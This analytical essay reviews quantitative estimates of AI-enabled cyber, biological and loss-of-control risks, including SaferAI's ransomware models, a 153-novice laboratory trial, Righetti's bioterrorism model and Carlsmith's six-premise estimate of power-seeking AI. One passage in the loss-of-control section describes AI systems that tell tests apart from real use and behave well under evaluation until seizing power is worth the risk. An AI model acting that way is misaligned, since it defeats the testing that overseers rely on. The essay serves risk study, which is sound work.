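The 3.1% is right only if the steps succeed or fail independently, but a company that is careless about one defence is often careless about others.

Suppose half of the targets are careless, and attackers complete each step 80% of the time against them but only 20% of the time against the careful half. The average for each step is still 50%, but the chance of completing all five steps is now (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) / 2, or 16.4%, because nearly all the successes are against careless targets. If AI raises the two rates to 90% and 50%, the average is 70%, as before, and the chance of completing all five steps is 31.1%.

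| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps are independent | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 times |
| Half of the targets are careless | 16.4% | 31.1% | 1.9 times |
| Steps all succeed or all fail | 50% | 70% | 1.4 times |

Ignoring the correlation makes the attack look much rarer than it is and greatly overstates how much AI helps the attacker. If some targets are careless and others careful, the total expected loss would rise by a factor of 5.7 instead of 16.

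SaferAI's models allow for some of this. The experts estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, and multiplying these chances is valid even when the steps are correlated. However, an expert has to take "the previous step succeeded" to mean that all the earlier ones did too. In the example without AI, the right answers are then 50%, 68%, 76%, 79% and 80%, and their product is about 16.4%. An expert who considers only the previous step will answer 68% every time after the first, giving a product of 10.7%. Few people could get these numbers right without a calculation, and the real questions are harder. For example, when an attacker has to repeat a step several times in one attack, the expert must combine all the occurrences into one probability in their head.

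The link to a benchmark score captures another part of the dependence between factors, because a more capable AI system raises several of them at once. The simulation also draws every factor from one expert before moving to the next expert, so a single chain doesn't mix one person's optimism with another's pessimism.

The models still leave out the extra attackers that a more profitable attack would attract, which pushes the estimate down, and the money victims would then spend on defence, which pushes it up. An alternative is to ask experts directly for next year's total losses and hope that they allow for both effects. But if their answers differed, it would be hard to tell whether they disagreed about AI, about criminals or about what the question meant. Asking the same panel for both total losses and the models' inputs would show how much the choice of method changes the estimate.

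### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

The team estimated losses for the best AI systems of October 2025, and for a hypothetical system that could do the hardest tasks they had chosen from both benchmarks. The October 2025 systems raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the amateur's invoice fraud. AI did not consistently help either amateurs or professionals more. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the biggest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that a shortage of infrastructure and the risk of arrest would limit attempts.

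For the ransomware attacks on small companies, the simulated experts' most likely value for the expected annual loss with October 2025 systems is $103 million, with a 90% range of $8.8 million to $1.7 billion. With the hypothetical system, the most likely value rises to $196 million, but the range of $30 million to $2.9 billion largely overlaps the first.

The baseline of $102 million is the product of the most likely values, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is far higher. The closeness of the two figures therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. Multiplying the most likely values in all three cases gives a fairer, though rough, comparison.

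| Most likely values | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | Both benchmarks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Harm per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected loss per year | $104 million | $258 million | $590 million |
| Multiple of the baseline | 1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

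The human experts estimated increases in total loss that were in some cases over ten times as large as those from the experts simulated by a language model. The two groups' estimates of the chances of success differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Eight of the nine scenarios have only simulated experts, so the estimated losses for those eight may all be too low. The human estimates may instead be too high, and there is no record that would show which group is closer.

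The human panel's estimates also had problems. Experts who know they disagree with the group might be expected to give wider ranges, so Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and their distance from the average. It was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with a mean of 0.38. One participant's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline, which they had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

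In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. Part of the reason was that the simulated experts thought the AI systems of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest seems to come from the arithmetic. To turn a range into an average, the models use a standard formula:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

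Suppose the baseline loss per attack is most likely $1 million but could be anywhere from $0.2 million to $10 million. The average is $2.4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI will raise the most likely loss to $1.2 million, with a narrower range of $0.8 million to $2 million. The average falls to $1.3 million, so the expected loss nearly halves even though the most likely loss has risen.

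Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but think the results can help rank risks and show whether they are rising or falling. The error in the averages makes even the ranking doubtful. It is largest where the baseline is most skewed, so it can rank one scenario below another for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparisons within the small-company scenario are more reliable, because human experts also worked on it and their estimates of the chances of success agreed with the language model's.

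### A network with the defenders in it

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) wrote *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* about how a developer or regulator can decide when an AI system poses too much cyber risk. They reviewed AI companies' published thresholds and found that most describe a worrying ability without connecting it to a specific threat or to much evidence. One company, Magic, does give a number in its policy, which refers to a system that makes it at least ten times cheaper to discover new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative, so that people can tell when they are getting close to one.

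They propose to do this with Bayesian networks. Their example is phishing, including how defenders can use AI against it. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows from causes to effects. Each quantity has a set of probabilities for every combination of values its causes can take. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but simplified ones that run in a single direction, from a benchmark score to a loss.

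A full network can also be used to work out the chance of one step from the result of another. As an invented example, suppose that AI writes 40% of phishing messages, and that 5% of those succeed compared with 2% of the others. Then 3.2% of all messages succeed, including the 2.0% that are both successful and written by AI. If an investigator finds a message that worked, the chance that AI wrote it is 2.0 / 3.2, or 62.5%. SaferAI's models give the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but they can't make this kind of inference because Murray and colleagues did not collect the probabilities it requires.

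Suppose half of the companies now install a filter that cuts the success rate of both AI-written and other messages to 1%. Across all companies, AI-written messages then succeed 3% of the time and other messages 1.5%, for an overall rate of 2.1%. If a regulator had set a limit of 2.5%, the filter would bring the rate back below it. But if AI later wrote 80% of the messages, the rate would rise to 2.7%, above the limit again. A threshold based only on what the AI system can do would miss both changes, because its abilities stayed the same.

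SaferAI's models hold defences constant because the team expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. That may be true of a small company with no security staff, but it is questionable for a large bank. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers must also weigh the benefits to defenders, since many of the same abilities are useful to both sides. For example, an AI system that helps criminals find security flaws can also help companies find and repair them. Leaving out the benefits to defenders makes the estimated losses too high, at least in the longer run.

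A fuller network needs more estimates. A quantity with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. If SaferAI had tied every factor to both benchmarks, each factor would have had 25 combinations of levels instead of 5 levels, and each expert would have had 250 questions instead of 50. The team had trouble finding people to answer 50. A network with many invented probabilities is no better than a simple chain with a few, so SaferAI's choice is reasonable for a first estimate of losses. But it seems worth including at least the main defences in a model used to decide whether an AI system has crossed a threshold.

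Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, such as when attackers change their methods in response to a better filter and defenders then change the filter again. An analyst can represent this by repeating the network for successive months or years, but each repetition needs new estimates of how the two sides will react. Without repetition, the network has the fault that the National Research Council found in the bioterrorism assessment, where the attackers' choices didn't depend on what the defenders did.

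### How the estimates have aged

SaferAI's models were meant to stay useful as AI improved, since an analyst only has to look up the estimate for a higher level of ability. But once AI systems can do the hardest tasks in both benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, the models can't represent further progress. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by October 2025. BountyBench was harder, and the best score the team used for it was 12.5%. The $590 million a year in the table is an estimate for one level of ability, so it isn't an upper limit.

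Some of the reasoning is already out of date. For the attack on a large electricity company, the simulated experts consistently assumed that AI could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits. OpenAI's safety framework, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, rates a system's cyber abilities "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at that level. Criminals don't necessarily have those abilities, because OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). But the October 2025 estimate for the electricity company no longer reflects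 the best AI available, and the result now depends much more on how many attackers can get unrestricted access.

The espionage estimate was in doubt within weeks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign against technology companies and government agencies. One campaign can't show that the group stole more than it would have without AI, but this one is hard to reconcile with the simulated experts' view that AI would mostly hinder such attackers.

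Jackson and colleagues also describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in one month. In SaferAI's baseline, a gang of ten succeeds about 13 times a year. The criminal's method was different from the gang's, and the case drew attention because it was unusual. But it suggests that the simulated experts may have been too quick to assume that AI would barely increase the number of attacks one person can make.

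Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions have the advantage of being testable. If a model predicts ten times the baseline damage and yearly losses don't move, something is wrong with the model. This test works for a tenfold rise across all ransomware, but much less well for the 2.5-fold rise in the small-company scenario. The ten gangs in the baseline collect about $21 million a year in ransoms, or 2.6% of the $813 million paid worldwide in 2024. If their take rose to $53 million, the world total would rise by only 4%.

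Ordinary variation would easily hide a change of that size. In Sophos's surveys, the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and fell by half in a later one. Even if AI made every kind of ransomware attack 2.5 times as damaging, better defences or a growing reluctance to pay could keep total damage flat. Since the models hold defences constant, a flat total would not show whether the uplift estimate was wrong or the defenders had caught up.

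A more useful test would check each factor separately, such as what share of break-ins end with the victim's data encrypted, and whether that share is higher among attackers known to use AI. The main obstacle is incomplete data, because attackers mostly reveal their successes, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations and can't report attacks they never noticed. Security companies that investigate break-ins have better records, and Murray and colleagues suggest using such private data to improve the baseline.

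## What do estimates of AI-enabled CBRN attacks rest on?

There are thousands of cybercrime cases a year, but very few people have ever attacked anyone with a biological weapon. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a review which found that terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people from 1970 to 2019. Five of them died in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, for which the FBI's main suspect was a professional anthrax researcher. A sect in Oregon made hundreds of people ill with salmonella in 1984 but killed nobody. Chemical weapons have been deadlier. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway alone killed more than a dozen people.

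As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has ever started an epidemic. Fifty years without one put the 95% upper limit on the annual probability at about 6%, but most expert estimates are 1% or lower. Even at 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of getting through the next ten years without an attack.

The record of attempts is less complete than the record of deaths, because police don't publicise every plot they stop and nobody reports the ones people abandon. Public sources list about eight incidents with the poison ricin in the United States this century. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually set out to use it, roughly 30 times the rate in public sources.

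### 0.3% a year, or 1.5%

The largest study of expert opinion on the subject is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. It surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which testers had found a particular AI capability in early 2026.

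The median expert's starting estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to identify what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The experts also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers had to keep their most advanced models' weights private and stop users from bypassing the safety rules, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk. The 0.4% depends on rules that cover every frontier developer, because safeguards on a company's servers don't affect a model that anyone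 can download.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

The experts' real estimate may not be 1.5%, even though o3 has passed the test, because people who thought the milestone was at least five years away were probably imagining a much more capable system, one that could do many other things as well. A later survey supports this reading. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists answered a similar question after o3 had passed the test, and their median was again 0.3%. The panels and the wording differed somewhat, but if passing the test made an epidemic five times as likely,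 the second panel should have given a higher estimate.

Estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the second panel put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The question covered accidental laboratory leaks as well as attacks, so even a perfect answer would not estimate the risk of terrorism alone.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

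At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described the existing research as nascent and often speculative. Most studies had asked people to answer questions or write plans. Such tasks don't show whether AI helps someone do the work by hand, which has to be tested in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in biology. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half of the participants, chosen at random, could use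 only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could plausibly explain that gap. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in the study. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes a modest hindrance, no effect (a value of 1) and a large benefit.

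The low success rates made it harder for the trial to detect an effect of AI. Its designers had expected about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The trial is more informative about large absolute changes. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the raw counts, runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. If AI had turned large numbers of beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, the trial would probably have detected it.

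### Why the null result may not last

How far the finding applies to later models depends on why people failed. The models often recommended the wrong DNA or materials, and better models should make fewer of these mistakes. Part of the problem was also how people used the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the AI to look at, and the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than the rest. Practice and easier interfaces could change that. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that part of the difficulty lay in manual skills that are hard to learn from text, and it is less clear that a smarter chatbot would fix this.

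Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", since newer models and tools had appeared before they published. The trial also made some things easier than they would be for a terrorist, who would have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials without attracting attention and connect all the steps, so the 6.6% is not the share of beginners who could make a dangerous virus.

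No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of tasks done on computers, found a much larger effect. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The AI models often did even better working alone. So the knowledge was available, and the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 roughly indicates how much can get lost between an answer on a screen and a result in a laboratory, though two studies with different tasks can't measure that loss precisely.

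Forecasters predicted higher success rates than the laboratory trial found. Before the results came out, the median predictions of the panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and the virologists did worst, at 30% and 40%. This panel overestimated how much AI would help people in the laboratory, although the earlier panel had underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test. An analyst therefore can't correct biological risk estimates simply by assuming that forecasters always expect too little of AI.

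After learning the results, 65 people estimated the risk of an epidemic again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median would be 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without. But they expected only 7% to succeed with AI if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

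### From a laboratory result to an epidemic

Righetti, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI and later one of the trial's two senior authors, built a model to connect such results to deaths. It covers one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group makes a known virus and releases it to start an epidemic. He asked what would happen if AI passed two tests. AI would pass the first if, in a trial, it raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It would pass the second if it helped such people write attack plans that a panel of security experts rated as satisfactory.

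The table gives his central estimates for three groups of people, with an arrow wherever AI changes a number. The last row is the product of the other rows.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also get the materials and evade the police | 65% | 26% | 26% |
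| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.2% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

The chance of an attack from any of the groups rises from about 0.8% a year without AI to 5.6% with it. Righetti assumes that one attack in five would grow into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, so the yearly risk of such an epidemic is 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. His simulations, which allow for uncertainty in each number, give 0.15% without AI (90% range: 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with it (0.15% to 12.75%).

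Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, and graduates for about 60% of the risk with it. The laboratory trial, however, recruited only novices. If AI makes the two less expert groups 1.42 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and changes nothing else, the yearly risk rises from 0.16% to 0.18%. At 2.62 times, the top of the trial's interval, it reaches 0.23%. Even the 4.16 from the computer-based study, which did not measure laboratory success, would raise it only to 0.29%. For models like those of mid-2025, knowing how much AI helps trained biologists would be more useful than knowing how much it helps novices.

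A fivefold improvement for the two less expert groups would roughly double the risk in this model. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave almost the same answer when they imagined a fivefold result in a future trial. This agreement is mildly reassuring about the model's arithmetic, but not about its inputs.

### What the trial can't measure

The table also shows how much the risk depends on intent. Righetti assumes that graduates and others would be twice as likely to try if AI made success more likely. This is a sensible attempt to let attackers respond to their opportunities, which the 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment failed to do. Without that doubling, the risk would rise to 0.7% instead of 1.1%, so nearly half of the increase comes from an assumption that no laboratory trial can test.

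His starting figures for intent are not much firmer. One database lists 13 people or groups who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and he counts about two science graduates in 30 years who might have chosen to cause an epidemic if they could have. He compares this with attempts to assassinate American presidents, which are about ten times as common per person. Some experts he consulted gave rates as high as 100 per million, but he suspected they had misread the question. His final range for graduates is 0.003 to 0.3 per million. Intelligence agencies may know more, but their information is secret.

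The number of capable people can be only partly counted. University statistics show how many people have biology degrees, but not how many of them could make a virus alone, which is why the estimate of 89,000 capable people worldwide has a range of 23,000 to 405,000. Laboratory trials can narrow this range more than any of the others. The second of Righetti's two AI tests, on planning an attack, changes nothing in the table. He argues that better plans would help but the additional people who got that far would be less able, and that the two effects roughly cancel.

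The one-in-five chance that an attacker who makes a virus goes on to cause an epidemic is also a judgement. It combines the chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic, the chance that the attacker picks the right one, and the chance that it spreads despite public health measures. Experts are split into two camps over whether such a design exists. Righetti gave their survey answers little weight and relied heavily on private conversations, which he doesn't describe because the details could help an attacker. He is right to withhold them, but this means outsiders can't check one of the most disputed numbers in the model.

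For the death toll he could use centuries of data on natural epidemics. He assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths and reports that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. But 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, nearly twice the 2,000 he reports. His published figures are the medians of his simulations, and a small chance of an enormous epidemic pulls the average well above the median. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, as quantities of this kind usually do, expected deaths are about four times as high as he reports.

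Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave median estimates of 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. Their agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence because they had read a draft containing his numbers, and some of their individual ranges did not overlap. Righetti's 0.15% also doesn't confirm the 0.3% from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, because he used that survey as a source and the two figures describe different events. His figure excludes states, larger groups and accidents but includes epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths.

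### Thresholds without probabilities

AI developers mostly publish another kind of judgement, about whether a model's capabilities have crossed a set threshold. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons.

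Neither statement includes a probability, and Righetti's model can't supply one for well-resourced groups because it covers only individuals and very small groups.

"Threshold not crossed" does not mean "low risk". In Righetti's model, AI help with known viruses raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. If AI can also help discover new viruses, the chance rises only slightly more, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 because the epidemics would be worse. An AI system could therefore stay below a threshold for novel weapons and still cause most of the increase in how often epidemics happen. If few people could use a system without safeguards, it could also add very little risk despite crossing the threshold.

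### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Researchers have concentrated on epidemics because a virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker reaches directly. Righetti calculates that attacks with non-contagious agents would have to happen more than ten times a year, with over 100 deaths each, to kill 1,000 people annually. He makes an exception for a very large anthrax attack, but thinks it would take a group with considerable resources. A 1993 study for the US Congress estimated that such an attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people.

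For nuclear and radiological weapons, the hardest part is usually getting the material, which an AI system can't supply. Researchers also disagree about the risk without AI. Years before chatbots became a concern, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models to estimate the likelihood of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions.

The omission of chemical weapons is stranger. They have killed more people in terrorist attacks than biological weapons have, so there is more data to start from, and estimates would not depend on guesses about whether a virus would spread. The likely death toll per attack is much smaller, which is a good reason to study epidemics first, but not to assume that AI adds little to the chemical risk.

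## Can loss of control be estimated when there is no baseline?

Forecasters estimating the risk of biological attacks can at least start by counting the people who have attempted one. Loss of control has no past cases to count and, unlike cyberattacks, does not happen at some rate without AI that forecasters could adjust.

Researchers also disagree about how loss of control would happen. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* mentions counts of up to five overlapping schools of thought, each concerned with different threats. An analyst can't simply add up the probabilities of each school's scenario, because the scenarios share many assumptions.

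Testing is also less informative than it is for a reactor valve, which works the same way whether or not an engineer is checking it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Carlsmith (2021) explains in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a system with unwanted long-term goals may have reason to behave well in tests, and even long after its release, until seizing power is worth the risk of getting caught. If a system misbehaved in none of 1,000 tests, the rule of three would normally put its rate of misbehaviour below 0.3%, but that limit doesn't apply to situations the system can tell apart from tests.

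### Carlsmith's six premises

In a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith split the risk into six premises about what will happen by 2070. They concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and can predict what they would gain from power over people. Each probability in the middle column assumes that the premises above it are true.

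| Premise | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
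| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the first premise is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He gave the second premise 80% because the ability to plan seems useful for many tasks people want AI to do, though collections of specialised systems might do them instead.

The argument is most uncertain at the third premise. Developers select AI systems for behaviour they can measure, without directly choosing or understanding the goals that result. However, Carlsmith thought that training systems not to seek power might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems unless a system deceived its developers. If the premise is still true, he expected careless developers to use dangerous systems and pressure others to follow. The $1 trillion of damage would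 be about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but would fall far short of ending human power. Governments might respond to a disaster of that size with measures that now seem out of the question, such as worldwide bans, so he gave the fifth premise only 40%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the premises. If he had become certain of the first two, his other numbers would give 9.9%. If he had instead raised the third and fifth from 40% to 57%, the total would be 10.4%. The first change would mean that such systems are definitely coming, while the second would mean that people are less able to control them. Readers deciding how to respond to the higher risk can't tell which change he had in mind.

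He warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%.

The total also depends on what counts as losing control. Carlsmith's figures give a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI systems do over $1 trillion of damage, which many people would call a loss of control even if humanity recovered.

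### Does splitting the risk into steps make it look too small?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of making something look unlikely by splitting it into many steps. People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. Someone who never assigns a step more than 90% will give even a certain event at most 53% if they split it into six steps, and at most 28% if they split it into twelve.

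People may also forget to update on the earlier steps when they estimate later ones. If AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, then testing and regulation have failed and earlier warnings have not been enough. The chance that people also fail to stop what follows should therefore be higher than it seems today.

Carlsmith discusses both problems and replies that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do need many conditions. As a check, he repeated the estimate with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence because, as he admits, he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

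*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) provides a slightly better check. Bates, a health economist, asked 42 people with an interest in AI risk six similar questions, on the assumption that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Multiplying the pooled answers gave 18.7%, while the same people's direct estimates of the overall risk pooled to 23.2%. The multi-step figure is lower, as critics of multi-step estimates would expect, but the difference is small. People who answer both kinds of question may adjust one answer to fit the other, so giving the two versions to separate groups would be a better test.

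Neither check helps with routes to disaster that the premises leave out. Carlsmith notes that a developer might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He therefore treats his total as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for the missing routes. His estimate excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI or in which AI does harm without seeking power.

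Nate Soares, another AI researcher, thinks the argument should start from the conditions for avoiding catastrophe rather than the conditions for causing it. In his view, many groups are trying to build AGI, any of them could cause a catastrophe, and several things have to go right to prevent one. Suppose survival depends on six conditions and an analyst again gives none of them more than 90%. The chance of survival is then at most 53%, so the risk is at least 47%. With Carlsmith's framing, the same 90% limit would keep the risk at or below 53%.

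*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* points out that humanity has usually coped with earlier threats without meeting a fixed list of conditions, which counts against Soares's framing. His best reply is that coping this way requires a chance to correct mistakes. Which framing is better therefore seems to depend mainly on whether people could recover after losing control of one dangerous system.

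Carlsmith also had doubts that would lower his estimate. He thought detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways their authors did not consider. He noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

### Replacing single numbers with ranges

Bates thought that the usual calculations ignored how uncertain each probability was. For each of six questions, his simulation picked one survey answer at random. It then multiplied the six answers together, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. He summarised them with the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7% he got by multiplying the pooled answers.

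Results like these cluster near zero because one low probability makes the whole product small, and the others can't exceed 100% to compensate. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, each with a 20% chance, so its probability is 4%. Now suppose each step is instead equally likely to have a 2% or a 38% chance. The four equally likely products are 0.04%, 0.76%, 0.76% and 14.4%. Their median is 0.76%, but their average is still 4%.

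*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports the same pattern for Carlsmith's numbers. In its model, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75% as uncertainty about each premise grows, while the average hardly changes. If the premises instead list what must go right for humanity to survive, extra uncertainty raises the median risk, so being less sure of the inputs doesn't by itself mean the world is safer or more dangerous.

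Bates took his method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of alien civilisations when there should apparently be many. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy would contain a million other civilisations or none, the average would be 500,000, but there would be a 50% chance that we are alone, so finding nobody would be no surprise. The spread of possibilities matters here because the question is how likely it is that the number is zero. Estimating how likely a catastrophe is requires the average of the possible risks instead.

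Readers of the essay objected to the 1.6% for this reason. If a machine is equally likely to have a 2% or a 50% chance of failing, its overall chance of failing is 26%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 12.5%. Bates's results also show that 1.6% can't be the arithmetic mean. If 5% of the simulations have a risk of at least 50%, those simulations alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean.

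The ordinary average of the 5,000 results is about 9.7%. The 18.7% is higher because Bates first pooled the answers to each question by their odds, which gives extra weight to answers close to 100%. The choice of average mattered because he wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder that offered prizes for changing its estimates of AI risk. The fund had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its strategy.

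Bates replied that survey answers are forecasts, and that geometric pooling is a reasonable default for forecasts. That defence would work if he had pooled each person's total, but his simulation combined one person's answer about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) with another person's answer about containing a system that misbehaves. Suppose a disaster needs four steps, and one forecaster gives each step a 90% chance while another gives each 10%. Their totals are 66% and 0.01%, which average 33%. If a simulation picks between their answers at random for each step, the average is only 6%. Bates acknowledged that correlated answers could break the method. The participants' direct estimate of 23.2% is a better summary of what they believed.

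The survey still helps identify where people disagree. Nearly all participants expected strong incentives to build AGI. The pooled probability that a misbehaving system would disempower humanity was 57% for the whole group, but 76% for the 14 participants who described themselves as at least marginally expert. This disagreement explains almost all of the difference between the experts' total and everyone else's. Better evidence about containment would therefore do more to resolve it than another forecast of when AGI will arrive.

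Changing a model's structure can also matter as much as changing its inputs. Bates later used the survey to model a race in which researchers might solve the alignment problem before a catastrophe. The estimated risk fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

### Putting the disagreement into software

The model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* runs in Analytica, a program that displays calculations as boxes joined by arrows. Users can enter their own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises or choose those of the reviewers Open Philanthropy asked to comment on his report. The reviewers' median overall probability was 9.15%, but the model has no overall figure for a few who were reluctant to accept how he divided the problem.

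The software can also fit a distribution to the reviewers' answers and calculate how the total varies. In one of the resulting graphs, half of expert opinion falls below 1% and a tenth above 15%. The 1% is hard to reconcile with the actual reviewers' median of 9.15%. The discrepancy probably arises at least partly because the model, like Bates's simulation, treats the answers to different premises as independent, so its simulated experts hold combinations of views that few real experts hold.

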